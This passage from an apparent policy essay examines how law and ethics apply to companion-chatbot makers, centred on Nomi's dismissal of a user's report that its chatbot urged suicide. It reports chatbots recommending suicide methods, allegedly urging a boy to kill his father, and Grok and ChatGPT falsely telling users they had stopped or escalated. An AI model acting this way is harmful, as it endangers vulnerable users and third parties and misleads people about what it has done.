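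By 1 January 2028, California's attorney general must also open a channel for complaints about companion chatbots. The channel is not limited to children, so Nowatzki's ticket could go there. If several unconnected people send similar complaints, the attorney general could spot a wider problem that none of them could see alone.

### Incidents too small for the frontier laws

SB 53 and the RAISE Act require reports of dangerous incidents, but they would probably not cover the ticket. They apply to frontier developers, companies that train models with an extremely large amount of computing power. Glimpse AI told eSafety that it does no initial training, even of its proprietary models, so it is almost certainly outside both laws.

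Suppose ChatGPT had sent Nowatzki the same messages. OpenAI is a frontier developer, so it would have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" after discovering it, according to the section of SB 53 reproduced by Counsel Stack, a legal research site. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, OpenAI would have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The shorter deadline applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents, so a user being suicidal or planning an attack would not be enough to trigger it.

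The statute recognises four kinds of incident. One is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee summarised as a risk of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The Tumbler Ridge shooting, with eight victims killed, would fall below that threshold. Two others are the theft or alteration of model weights that leads to death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that increases catastrophic risk.

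The fourth kind, loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury, has no minimum number of victims. A lawyer could argue that a developer has lost control of a chatbot if it urges people to kill themselves when the developer doesn't want it to. OpenAI would reply that "loss of control" refers to a system people can no longer direct or stop, and that it could have changed or withdrawn the model at any time. In any case, Nowatzki was not injured.

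New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026. The act gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days under California's law, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. New York's law will not cover smaller incidents than California's, because the two define catastrophic risk identically, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* points out.

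Members of the public can also report incidents under the RAISE Act. But IRMI, an insurance and risk management publisher, says a report must include the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, and few support tickets could meet that requirement. The Act gives victims no right to sue. California's law protects whistleblowers, which is an advantage for insiders like Shane Jones at Microsoft. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) lists those protections as a difference between the two laws.

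Lawmakers had good reasons to keep these laws narrow. They were worried about rare disasters, and an office that received a report of every disturbing chatbot reply might overlook one about a biological weapon. But a chatbot could contribute to many separate deaths without causing an incident that either state's office would hear about.

### One ticket under three European duties

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to report a serious incident to the authorities in the country where it happened. Serious incidents include those that lead, directly or indirectly, to a person's death or serious harm to their health. The provider must report as soon as it establishes a reasonable likelihood that its system caused the incident, and no later than 15 days after learning of it. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a widespread violation or a serious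 disruption of critical infrastructure.

The EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for standalone systems, such as recruitment software, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. Until the rules apply to a system, it can't count as high-risk, so Article 73 has little practical effect.

The delay makes little difference to Nomi, because the Act's list of high-risk uses covers fields such as hiring, education and policing but not companionship. OpenAI has a separate duty, as a provider of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", to track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. A report from relatives that someone had died after ChatGPT encouraged suicide could start that process, but Nowatzki's ticket would not, because he was unharmed.

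The EU's General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since December 2024, fits the ticket much better. Manufacturers must give consumers a way to submit complaints, investigate those that allege a product is dangerous, and keep an internal register of them. They must also notify the authorities of accidents that cause death or serious harm. It is the only law in the table that could require Glimpse AI to investigate a complaint about suicide from a user who was never in danger.

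It is less clear whether the regulation covers an app. Its definition of a product refers to an "item" and does not mention software, whereas the definition in the EU's new Product Liability Directive does. Supporters of a broad reading can cite the requirement that manufacturers consider a product's ability to learn, and the recitals that mention risks to mental health from connected products. A chatbot company can answer that those passages are about objects such as smart toys. The regulation would cover a talking bear with a chatbot inside, but a court may have to decide whether it covers the same chatbot on a phone.

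Even if the regulation applies, it does not require a company to adopt the fix a user suggests. Glimpse AI could investigate, record the complaint in its register and still reject the hard stop. The register might then become evidence if someone else got hurt.

### The Australian notices

Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, can question companies without waiting for a complaint. On 16 October 2025 it sent legal notices to the companies behind Nomi, Character.AI, Chai and Chub AI. The notices asked how the companies checked ages, enforced their terms, staffed their safety teams, trained and tested their models, and screened users' messages and the chatbots' replies. eSafety said companies that failed to comply could face penalties of up to A$825,000 a day.

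The regulator published its findings in March 2026. They cover July to September 2025, and some of the changes came later:

| | Staff responsible for safety | Confirmed user reports about self-harm | Directed users to help when their prompts mentioned self-harm | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | 37 | 642 | Yes | Added age checks in Australia and removed chat for under-18s |
| Chai | 6.5 | 28 | No | Ended free access in Australia; upgraded its reporting system |
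| Nomi | 0 | 2 | No | Added a hidden instruction against encouraging self-harm; promised more age checks |
| Chub AI | 0 | Not covered by its terms | No | Withdrew from Australia |

Character.AI's 37 people included 16 moderators, 11 of them contractors. Nomi had seven staff in total. It told eSafety that they spent some time on safety but that none was dedicated to it. The specialist who answered Nowatzki's ticket therefore probably had no safety team to send it to.

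Two confirmed reports in three months is surprisingly low for Nomi. The figure includes only reports that the company confirmed as breaches of its own terms of service, which did not specifically prohibit instruction in suicide, so a report like Nowatzki's might not have counted. A regulator that compares companies by their confirmed reports could reward the one with the weakest rules and the fewest people checking reports.

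Nomi did not screen users' messages for self-harm on half of its models, including its proprietary one. It told eSafety that a properly trained language model learns to notice distress and respond with empathy, which is close to what its representative had told Guo. This argument is odd given that Nowatzki's default companion had already responded to despair by recommending methods. Chai described a replacement model that gave users "resources and de-escalation for self-harm", but eSafety found that it did not direct them to support.

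eSafety did not test the companies' answers, and its notices may not have caused every change. Chub AI blocked Australian users on 1 October, two weeks before the notices went out, although eSafety links the withdrawal to its discussions with the company. Still, the notices led companies to disclose facts that a user could not have obtained from a support desk. Nomi also reported that it had tightened its instructions on self-harm after the period eSafety asked about.

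Since 9 March 2026, Australia has also had enforceable codes that require companion chatbots to provide crisis and mental health information and clear ways for users to report problems. Breaching a direction to comply can cost a company up to A$49.5 million, according to eSafety.

### A 48-hour deadline for intimate images

The US federal Take It Down Act requires a platform to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person it shows, or someone acting for that person. The rule covers realistic AI-generated images as well as photographs. The request must include a signature, enough information to find the image and a statement that the person shown did not consent to its publication. The platform must also make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies.

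Such a deadline might have helped Cecilia Barnes, who waited two months for Yahoo to take down fake profiles with nude pictures of her. But she could not have sued Yahoo for missing it, because the Federal Trade Commission enforces the removal rule and victims have no right to sue under it.

The removal rule took effect on 19 May 2026, a few months after a scandal that shows its limits. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including more than 20,000 that appeared to show children. X first limited Grok's image generation to paying users, and later announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing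 clothing.

The 48-hour rule would have helped some of these people if it had been in force. X is plainly a platform for users' content, and a victim could have sent it a link to each picture. But the Act covers nudity and sexually explicit conduct, whereas many of the images showed women in bikinis or transparent clothes. A victim would also have had to find the pictures first, and some users could have made them privately.

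More importantly, the Act does not require any change to Grok. X could remove a picture within an hour, and another user could ask Grok for a slightly different one a minute later. Because the new picture would not be an identical copy, the victim would have to send another removal request. A rule about individual images works reasonably well when a former boyfriend posts ten photographs, but much less well when a system can make thousands.

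Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI in January 2026. She alleges that when she objected to sexualised pictures of herself, Grok replied that it would stop but kept producing them. If so, her experience was much like that of Allan Brooks, who was told by ChatGPT that it would escalate his conversation for review. A court can hardly treat such a reply as proof that an employee read the complaint, but xAI supplied the chatbot that, by her account, told her it had dealt with the problem.

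Critics of the Act worry that platforms will remove lawful pictures without checking, because they are not liable for removing an image in good faith. The appeals court in *Zeran* had the same fear about liability for defamatory posts. The danger is smaller when the law covers only intimate images, since a false request is easier to recognise and the public rarely loses much if a platform wrongly removes one.

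None of this would help with Nowatzki's ticket, because it was about text. A companion app that mainly produces private conversations also probably isn't a covered platform.

### Treadmills and medical devices

Makers of ordinary consumer products have had to report dangers to the US government for decades. Under section 15(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act, a company must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission within 24 hours of obtaining information that reasonably suggests a serious hazard, even if nobody has been injured. The company may first investigate a doubtful complaint, but normally for no more than ten working days.

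In December 2018, the exercise equipment company Peloton began receiving reports of people and objects getting pulled under the back of its Tread+ treadmill. By the time it notified the U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission, it had more than 150 reports, and a child had died. In 2023 it agreed to pay about $19 million to settle charges that it had failed to report the hazard promptly and had distributed recalled treadmills.

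Medical device rules go further by requiring manufacturers to keep complaint files and to record the reason if they decide not to investigate a complaint. A manufacturer generally has 30 days to tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about a death or serious injury that its device may have helped cause. The same deadline applies to a malfunction that would be likely to cause either if it happened again.

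The malfunction rule most closely matches what Nowatzki reported, because it does not require an injury. If Nomi were a medical device, his ticket would probably have gone into a complaint file, and Glimpse AI would have had to decide whether to report it to the FDA. Companies generally avoid these rules by selling a chatbot as a companion rather than as a treatment for a medical condition. The consumer product rules suit physical articles much better than apps.

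A chatbot version of these rules would need a threshold for which complaints companies must report. Device makers send the FDA more than a million reports a year, and many contain too little information to show what went wrong. An app with millions of users could generate a similar volume of unhelpful reports. Requiring companies to log every safety complaint but report only credible, serious ones would cost much less than requiring them to report everything, though companies would decide which complaints qualify.

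### When breaking a statute proves negligence

A statute can help an injured person even if it does not itself give them a right to sue. Under the doctrine of negligence per se, a court treats a violation of the statute as proof that the defendant was careless. In *Martin v. Herzog* (1920), a man died in a collision at night while driving a buggy without the lights that New York law required. Judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote that the omission was negligence in itself and that a jury could not excuse it.

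Under section 669 of California's Evidence Code, a company that violates a law is presumed negligent if the violation caused the injury, the injury is of the kind the law was meant to prevent, and the injured person belongs to the group the law was meant to protect. The company can rebut the presumption by showing that it did what a careful person who wanted to obey the law would have done. Some other states treat a violation only as evidence of negligence for the jury to weigh.

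The English case *Gorris v. Scott* (1874) is the usual illustration of the second condition. A shipowner carried sheep without the pens that the law required, and a storm washed the sheep overboard. Pens would have saved them, but their owner lost his claim because the law was meant to stop the spread of disease.

SB 243 would help a suicidal user bring a claim. Suppose that a Californian tells a Nomi companion that she wants to die, gets no crisis referral and injures herself. She belongs to the group the legislature wanted to protect and suffered the kind of harm it wanted to prevent, so she would not have to persuade a jury that a reasonable company would have given her a referral. She would still have to prove that a referral would have made a difference. A company would probably dispute that by citing Adam Raine, who died by suicide even though, by OpenAI's account, ChatGPT had referred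 him to help 100 times.

These laws would help third parties less. Suzanne Adams's estate could not easily use a law about self-harm, even if it had been in force when her son killed her. Adam's Law may be more useful in a case like the one McCarthy acted out, because it requires reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from encouraging a child to hurt others. A father whose son attacked him could argue that the legislature meant to protect people like him. The company would answer that the chapter's title refers to children's safety and that the chapter gives only the child a right to sue.

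Violations of a reporting duty are the hardest for an injured person to use in a lawsuit. If OpenAI failed to tell California about an incident within 15 days, a person hurt on the twentieth day would have to show that the state would have acted on the report in time to prevent the injury. It is easier to show that a failure to investigate complaints led to an injury, because an investigation could have led the company itself to fix the fault.

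American courts usually treat compliance with a statute as evidence of care and not as a complete defence, although companies sometimes argue that it proves they were careful. The duties in California's SB 243 also add to those under other laws, so an operator that shows the required crisis referral may still be negligent if its chatbot then recommends a suicide method.

### Whether reports should be confidential

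California exempts critical safety incident reports filed under SB 53 from its public records law. According to GovBuddy's copy of Adam's Law, the child safety audits that operators send to the attorney general are confidential, but operators must post a summary online. The first audits are due by 2029, though operators with less than $500 million in yearly revenue, which would include a company of Nomi's size, are exempt until 2032.

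The usual argument for confidentiality is that people report more honestly if they don't expect their reports to appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit. American aviation relies partly on this principle. Pilots can report their own mistakes confidentially to a programme run by NASA, and regulators generally do not fine them for unintentional violations they report promptly. The programme has collected reports of very many near misses that investigators would otherwise never have heard about.

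A pilot may be the only person who knows what happened, but when a user complains to a chatbot company, the user knows too. The law also requires the company to report, so it should not need a reward. But the company still decides whether an event meets the definition of a reportable event and how fully to describe it. If every report is certain to reach a plaintiff's lawyer, the company's own lawyers will read that definition as narrowly as they can.

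Keeping these reports secret also harms people. A parent choosing an app cannot act on a warning that only a state office has seen, and another developer with a similar chatbot cannot learn from the failure. An injured person who later sues may not know that the company reported the same problem a year earlier. The Consumer Product Safety Commission has long had this problem, because the law restricts what it may publish about a named company's product before the company agrees to a recall or other remedy.

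The rule for hospitals is a better compromise. Under a 2005 federal law, the analysis a hospital prepares for a patient safety organisation is privileged, so a patient suing the hospital generally cannot obtain it. The patient's own medical records are not privileged, and the hospital cannot make them so by sending copies to the organisation. A similar rule for chatbots would protect a company's frank internal study of why a safety control failed, but plaintiffs could still obtain the user's support ticket, the company's reply and the chat logs through discovery.

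California's new laws do not make clear whether reports exempt from public records law can also be withheld from plaintiffs. Such an exemption stops a journalist from requesting a report from the state, but it does not normally stop a plaintiff from requesting the company's own copy. Adam's Law requires operators to keep an unredacted copy of each audit for as long as the chatbot is available and for five years afterwards. Plaintiffs will ask for these copies, and operators will probably argue that the confidentiality rule covers them.

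### Attorneys general and ignored warnings

State attorneys general can act on complaints without a chatbot statute because consumer protection laws already prohibit deceptive and unfair business practices. A state can often enforce these laws without proving that any particular user was injured, a requirement that would defeat a suit by Nowatzki.

Kentucky's attorney general, Russell Coleman, sued Character Technologies in January 2026, alleging that the company put profits ahead of children's safety and misled the public about the dangers of its app, including encouragement of suicide and self-harm. The company had already faced lawsuits over such harms for more than a year. In a case like this, earlier warnings can help show whether the company was honest as well as whether it was careful. A company that calls its chatbot safe before anyone complains may be wrong, but it has a much weaker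 excuse for repeating the statement after several credible reports.

Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton began investigating Character.AI in December 2024. In August 2025 he sent legal demands for information to the company and to Meta, over concerns that they were presenting chatbots as mental health tools. Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI in April 2026 over the Florida State University shooting. Although an investigation does not establish that a company ignored a warning, it can give the state access to support tickets and internal messages before any lawsuit. An injured user usually has to sue and get past a motion to dismiss before obtaining such records.

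Character Technologies' bankruptcy is also less of an obstacle for a state than for injured people. The automatic stay halts their lawsuits but generally does not stop a government from enforcing its consumer protection laws. Kentucky could still seek an order requiring changes to the app, although it would have to wait with the other creditors to collect any money.

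## The moral case for and against adding controls

When Nowatzki complained to Nomi in January 2025, hardly any law required its developer, Glimpse AI, to add a crisis-line message, and he had no injury for a court to compensate. He could still say the company had behaved badly. If two companies ignore the same report, they seem equally careless even if only one company's user gets hurt.

### Ignorance that excuses and ignorance that doesn't

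How much blame a company deserves depends partly on what it knew. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) gives the example of a man who presses a button, thinking it is a light switch. The button starts a treadmill, and a woman standing on it falls and breaks her arm. His ignorance excuses him if he had no reason to suspect this would happen. But if he never read the caution sign above the button, his ignorance is his own fault, and most philosophers think it does not fully excuse him. The philosopher Holly Smith calls his failure to read the sign a "benighting act", meaning an act or omission that leaves someone unaware that what they do later is wrong.

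A chatbot company that tests its product properly but misses a rare failure has a good excuse, while one that never tests, or deletes its support tickets unread, is to blame for not knowing. Glimpse AI read Nowatzki's ticket, so it knew about the risk. If it believed that only "malicious users" would see such messages, it could easily have checked.

Philosophers disagree about when people are to blame for their ignorance. *Ethics of ignorance* (Wieland, 2020) describes two views. Volitionists blame people only if they were aware that they ought to find out more. Attributionists blame them whenever the ignorance comes from a lack of moral concern. A support worker who closes a ticket about suicide without realising that anyone should investigate it might escape blame on the first view but not on the second.

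William FitzPatrick takes a position close to the second view. He imagines a ruthless businessman who sincerely thinks his methods are acceptable, and blames him because his ignorance comes from vices such as dismissiveness and incuriosity. Neil Levy objects that we cannot reasonably expect people to correct vices they do not recognise in themselves. This objection has some force when nobody has challenged the businessman, but much less when a customer has written to explain the problem, because the letter gives him a reason to examine his methods.

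In *How to Theorise about the Criminal Law*, Webster describes Alexander Sarch's argument that, other things being equal, a wilfully ignorant person who is culpable enough for failing to inform himself is as culpable as someone who knew. Sarch also applies his theory to corporations, where the problem is harder because one employee may read a report and another decide what to do. Managers who arrange for safety reports never to reach them have committed a "benighting act", meaning an act that causes their own later ignorance, even if they later know nothing about any particular complaint.

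### Leaving a dangerous product running

Many people think that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it. A company that refuses to add a control may therefore argue that it only failed to prevent a suicide.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* describes several ways to distinguish the two. For Philippa Foot, doing harm includes keeping a harmful sequence going when it would otherwise have stopped. Warren Quinn imagines a passenger on a train heading towards someone tied to the tracks. The passenger could stop the train but wants to reach his destination. Quinn thinks the passenger kills that person even though he does not act, because he wants the train to keep going. If he had some other reason for not stopping it, and would not have minded if someone else had, he would only be letting the person die.

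A company that leaves its chatbot unchanged because it wants the revenue or the users' attention resembles Quinn's passenger, and it would certainly object if someone else switched the service off. The comparison is imperfect because the train is sure to kill, whereas the chatbot endangers only some users, and because a user who dies by suicide carries out the final act himself.

Another example in the encyclopedia is closer to the developer's situation. One morning, a woman poisons a teapot from which a man drinks every afternoon. She can still warn him. Staying silent seems worse than failing to rescue a stranger, though it is not a second poisoning. Nathan Hanna suggests that she must warn him even if she could save five other people from drowning instead. A company that released its chatbot in good faith did nothing as bad as poisoning the tea. But once it receives a credible report,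 it is in a similar position to the woman before the man drinks, because its own earlier act will cause the harm unless it acts again.

This affects Nowatzki's two requests differently. Preventing the chatbot from encouraging suicide stops the company's own product from making the danger worse. Showing a crisis line to someone who was already suicidal is more like a rescue, and the duty to rescue is usually weaker, but this rescue is very easy. Jonathan Bennett, who doubts that the difference between doing and allowing matters in itself, thinks it is worse to be responsible for a harm one could easily have avoided. Refusing to show the crisis line is hard to defend on his view or on Quinn's.

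### The best case for refusing a control

A control meant for a small minority of users could spoil the app for the rest. Adults don't need permission to read bleak novels, play violent games or talk about death. In October 2025 Sam Altman wrote that adults who are not at serious risk should have "a great deal of freedom" in how they use ChatGPT (quoted in Lazzaro, 2025, *The creator of an AI therapy app shut it down*). Guo reports that Nomi's users spend an average of 41 minutes a day chatting with their companions, and that many praise the unfiltered conversations.

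Adding controls could also insult the minority of users they are meant to protect. *GrandGuard* (2026), a project on chatbot safety for older people, acknowledges that refusing harmless requests can reduce their autonomy, and describes the challenge as protecting them "without assuming incapacity". The same challenge applies to people with depression, since someone who has suicidal thoughts can usually still decide whom to talk to about them.

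Frank conversation may also help. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) explains that suicide prevention courses teach laypeople to ask directly about suicide. A 2014 review by Tommy Dazzi and colleagues found no study in which asking people about suicide had significantly increased suicidal thoughts. But a trained person asking a careful question is very different from a chatbot agreeing with a user. Psychiatric Times (2025) argues that suicidal patients should not use chatbots at all, because chatbots tend to validate what users say, which can turn an impulse into an act.

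A control can hurt the person it is meant to protect. Ni and Yang (2025), in *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, describe a user who felt that a chatbot understood her completely until a safety warning interrupted the conversation and left her distressed and isolated. They compare this to a therapist suddenly abandoning a patient, and fear that such an interruption could discourage people from seeking help again. They suggest that a chatbot should explain its limits before a crisis, acknowledge the user's distress, say plainly which rule restricts it, and offer choices such as a calming exercise or help with a message to a friend.

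Ni and Yang rely on users' accounts and on research about human therapy, and have not tested their alternative. There is little evidence for any other design either. Nepal and colleagues found that 17 chatbots all recommended outside help when a simulated user mentioned suicide, but some dropped the subject after the user refused once, while others repeated the advice ten times. The researchers say nobody knows how persistent a chatbot should be.

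The last reason against adding controls is privacy. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026) points out that people expect privacy when they disclose suicidal thoughts, yet preventing suicide often requires sharing information. Privacy counts against alerting parents or the police, but not against an automatic message that only the user sees.

Together these reasons make a good case against ending every conversation that mentions suicide, but they do not support a default companion that urges its user to die. A company could let adults who want dark fiction choose it, but Nowatzki's conversation with his second companion was not fiction.

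### The chatbot's "thoughts"

Nomi's support specialist gave a much weaker reason, that the company did not want to censor the AI's "thoughts". Nowatzki denied that the bots had thoughts and wrote that the company should care more about its users than about giving the bots "illusory 'agency'". He told Guo that the chatbot was a "yes-and machine" and that if he said he was suicidal, it would respond as enthusiastically as it would to anything else.

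Meetali Jain, the lawyer in the Character.AI case, told Guo that what Nomi calls censorship is just guardrails, the ordinary rules and filters that keep harmful content out of a chatbot's replies. She said the idea of a sentient AI that people can manage but not fully tame contradicts what we know about how developers program these systems. Jonathan May, who builds empathetic chatbots at the University of Southern California, said it was "irresponsible" to describe a model as having a self. He pointed out that Nomi's website advertised a companion "with memory and a soul".

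The specialist's argument would fail even if Jain and May were wrong about chatbots' minds. Human employees have thoughts, but a helpline would still dismiss one who told callers to kill themselves. Glimpse AI also says it keeps teaching its chatbot how to respond, so it can hardly object in principle to teaching it different responses.

The specialist may have used "censorship" loosely, to make the point that users value conversations without a corporate filter. That argument appeals to adults' freedom, and the company would have done better to make it openly.

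### People who never agreed to the product

An adult who downloads a companion app accepts at least some risk. The father in Samuel McCarthy's test, whose son's companion allegedly urged the boy to murder him, would not have accepted any, so the argument from adults' freedom does little to justify putting him at risk. Even John Stuart Mill, who thought society should not restrict adults for their own good, allowed it to restrict them to prevent harm to others.

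There is still some value in letting a chatbot talk frankly with a user who has violent thoughts, because an abrupt refusal could leave him angrier and more alone. But after dangerous outputs have been reported, a company that makes this argument has to show that the conversation makes other people safer, since comforting the user does not justify endangering someone else, such as his father. Privacy matters in deciding whether to call the police, but it is not a reason to let the chatbot keep encouraging violence.

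A company might argue that it need not add controls because people constantly impose risks on strangers, for instance by driving. Most people accept the risk from driving because nearly everyone benefits from roads and drivers must keep their brakes in working order. But a father put at risk by his son's companion app gets little benefit from it, and the company has not added controls to reduce that risk.

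It matters that the son would carry out the attack. Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland treat enabling harm as a third category, alongside doing harm and allowing it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they hold that a person should accept a greater burden to avoid enabling harm than to avoid merely allowing it, and a still greater burden to avoid doing it. A chatbot company that makes an attack easier may be an enabler. It would then owe the father more than a bystander would, but less than if it had attacked him itself.

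### Lange's fiduciary account

The philosopher Benjamin Lange offers a different basis for a company's duties to its users. In *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (August 2026), he argues that the developer of an AI assistant people use over long periods resembles a fiduciary, such as a trustee, who must use power over another person's affairs for that person's benefit. The developer controls features that affect users' health and judgement, and users come to rely on the developer without seeing enough of its work to protect themselves.

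Employers have power over their staff without being their fiduciaries, so Lange also requires that the developer has undertaken to act in users' interests. He thinks a developer can do this through design, because an assistant that presents itself as attentive and concerned invites people to rely on it, whatever the terms of service say. A companion "with a soul" is a clear example.

Lange derives four duties:

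- **Loyalty:** the developer must not put its own interest in keeping people engaged above their welfare.
- **Care:** it must make informed decisions, which includes finding out what it needs to know.
- **Candour:** it must tell users important facts, including changes to the product.
- **Good faith:** it must use its power only for purposes consistent with the relationship that users entered.

The duty of care applies most directly to unanswered reports. Some harms, such as a growing delusion or dependence on a chatbot, develop over weeks or months. A user who sees one exchange at a time may not notice, but the developer could find the pattern in data from many conversations. Lange argues that the developer must look for such patterns, and that if it could have detected one and didn't, it has breached its duty, even if nobody could have prevented the harm. This goes further than negligence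 law, which requires an injury.

Lange also argues that a developer may build a system that hides conversations from its own staff to protect privacy, but not to avoid learning what it has a duty to know. Because the same system could serve either purpose, he wants companies to document their procedures so that others can review their reasons. But a company can always record privacy as its reason, even when it isn't. Lange's stronger proposal is that when a developer says monitoring would cost too much, reviewers with no commercial tie to it should be able to examine its data and cost models and publish what they find.

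The duty of good faith gives some support to companies that refuse to add controls. A trustee who invests competently but according to her own ideology exceeds her authority. Lange thinks a developer also exceeds its authority if it changes an assistant to suit its own view of what is good for users, even if that view is correct. He cites research on the companion app Replika, where the share of posts about mental health in a user community rose roughly fivefold after an undisclosed update changed how companions behaved.

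Lange allows changes made to obey the law, prevent abuse, or protect children and third parties, if that is the real reason for them. Other changes made for users' own good need a stronger justification and, where possible, a setting that lets users choose. On this account, Glimpse AI had some reason to hesitate before imposing a hard stop on adults in January 2025. It had much less reason to let its chatbot keep encouraging suicide, because few users had signed up for that. California now requires a crisis referral, so good faith is no longer a reason for the company to refuse one there.

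Critics of earlier proposals to treat technology companies as fiduciaries doubted that a business could be loyal to users whose attention it sells, and feared that the label would replace stronger regulation. Lange answers by applying his account only to long-term use of AI assistants and by presenting it as an addition to regulation. A more serious gap here is that a fiduciary owes its duties to the beneficiary, in this case the user. Lange permits a developer to change its product to protect the father in McCarthy's test, but his account gives the father no claim to that protection, which has to come from the ordinary duty not to endanger other people.

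### Privacy and the limits of small firms

A company that looks for harm in users' conversations gains power over them. Lange acknowledges this but does not resolve the conflict between looking for harm and protecting privacy.

Part of the conflict is avoidable. Software can count worrying conversations without an employee reading them, as OpenAI's weekly estimates suggest. A company can also learn a great deal from test accounts, as Nowatzki did from his second companion, without invading anyone's privacy. Privacy therefore does not excuse a failure to test, though it may excuse a company for not reading its users' chats. Test accounts are less useful for studying the slow harms that most concern Lange, but a small company could study those by asking some users for permission to analyse their conversations.

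Paying for controls is a harder problem. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) reviewed dozens of companion and role-play platforms and found that small teams or solo developers ran some of them. An independent review of the kind Lange proposes could cost more than such a business earns. Yet the duties he proposes grow more demanding as users disclose more and rely more on the product, regardless of the company's size. A solo developer of a companion app may therefore need to take more care than a large company that makes a spreadsheet assistant.

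Requiring even a solo developer to take basic precautions is harsh but probably right, just as a restaurant with one cook still has to keep its meat cold. He can't reasonably be expected to monitor conversations as OpenAI can, but he can run a short set of test conversations after each update and read his email. Lange says that a developer must stop an activity if it can neither remove a conflict of interest nor keep the conflict from affecting its decisions. Similarly, it seems that a developer who cannot even check whether his chatbot encourages suicide must stop running it.

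### What a company owes the person who reports

Nowatzki did Glimpse AI a favour by reporting a dangerous failure and suggesting how to fix it. At a minimum, a company owes someone like him an answer from a person who has understood the report.

The company also owes the user reasons for its response, partly because they let him correct a mistake. If the specialist had said that only manipulated chatbots behaved this way, Nowatzki could have replied with his second test. The reasons can be brief, and the company need not keep arguing with everyone who writes to it. Sometimes it cannot say much, but OpenAI could have told Jane Doe that it had reviewed her stalker's account without revealing what he had written there.

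People who get no useful answer may go elsewhere. In July 2026 The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) reported Jain's estimate that about 250 people had contacted her organisation since May 2024 about harms they attributed to chatbots. Their reports may have reached a lawyer but not the engineers who could have fixed the problem.

A company must not retaliate against users who report dangerous outputs. Nowatzki was excluded from Nomi's Discord chat for a week. This may have been a routine penalty for posting disturbing screenshots, but without an explanation it looked like punishment for complaining. A moderator can remove a graphic post to protect other users and still thank the person who reported the problem.

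Outside testers have more to fear, because probing a chatbot for dangerous outputs often breaks its terms of use. In 2024 Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues proposed that AI companies offer two "safe harbours" for good-faith research. Companies would promise not to sue researchers who follow agreed rules for disclosing what they find (the legal safe harbour) and would protect their accounts from suspension (the technical one). In 2025 Longpre and a larger group also proposed a standard report form and a shared system for sending a report to every company whose product may have the same flaw.

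These protections might have improved the exchange over Raffaele Ciriello's tests, because legal liability was one reason The Conversation withheld his full transcript from Glimpse AI. If the company had promised not to sue, he could have shared more. But a company's promise does not bind prosecutors, which matters when a test produces sexual content involving a child. Only a change in the law could fully protect a researcher in that case, and legislators would have to write it carefully to keep offenders from posing as testers.

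A safe harbour also needs limits to protect users. It should cover testers who talk to a companion chatbot from their own accounts, but not those who break into other people's conversations. It should not require a company to accept a tester's conclusions.

### Founders who withdrew their chatbots

A few developers have shut down their products after seeing signs of danger. Luke Whiting and Max Ockner built AI characters that chatted with people on Instagram and asked for a few dollars after a certain number of messages. The most promising character was a tarot reader named Iris Winter. Platformer's *These founders realized their bot was unsafe* reports that, as thousands of messages arrived, the founders saw that some users were close to homelessness or having thoughts of self-harm, and that a few were talking to the bot incessantly. They shut the bot down because of what they read in users'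 messages, without needing a complaint.

Joe Braidwood and the psychologist Richard Stott founded Yara AI, a therapy app with a few thousand users, and closed it in November 2025. They had tried filters, supervision by other AI systems, and a separate mode that directed people to human help. Braidwood said AI becomes "dangerous" when someone in crisis reaches out. He told Lazzaro that nothing alarming had ever happened on Yara, but that reports about other chatbots and OpenAI's figures on suicidal users had convinced him to stop.

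Yara's case involved financial pressure as well as conscience. The company had run out of money in July, and an Illinois law banning AI therapy had made it harder to raise more. But Braidwood says he held back from pitching to an interested investor because of his safety concerns, so the two motives are hard to separate.

Closing a chatbot can hurt people too. Wilkins's *AI Companion App Shuts Down Amid Controversy* reports that when the companion app Dot shut down, its founders acknowledged that many users would lose "a friend, confidante, and companion". Common Sense Media's *AI Mental Health Apps* reports that two apps, Earkick and Youper, with more than three million reported users between them, disappeared from one or both major app stores without notice or referrals to other care. Yara's closing notice, by contrast, listed crisis lines and other resources. Stopping before launch is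 easier, as the Vitiligo Research Foundation did when it paused a planned therapy bot after reading about harm from other chatbots.

Glimpse AI could have added controls to Nomi instead of closing it or leaving it unchanged. Withdrawal is the right choice when a company cannot make its product reasonably safe, but Glimpse AI had not yet tried the easiest precaution. Even when withdrawal is right, some users will move to another chatbot that may be no safer. Braidwood expected this, so he published Yara's mode-switching software and templates for putting stricter limits on popular chatbots.
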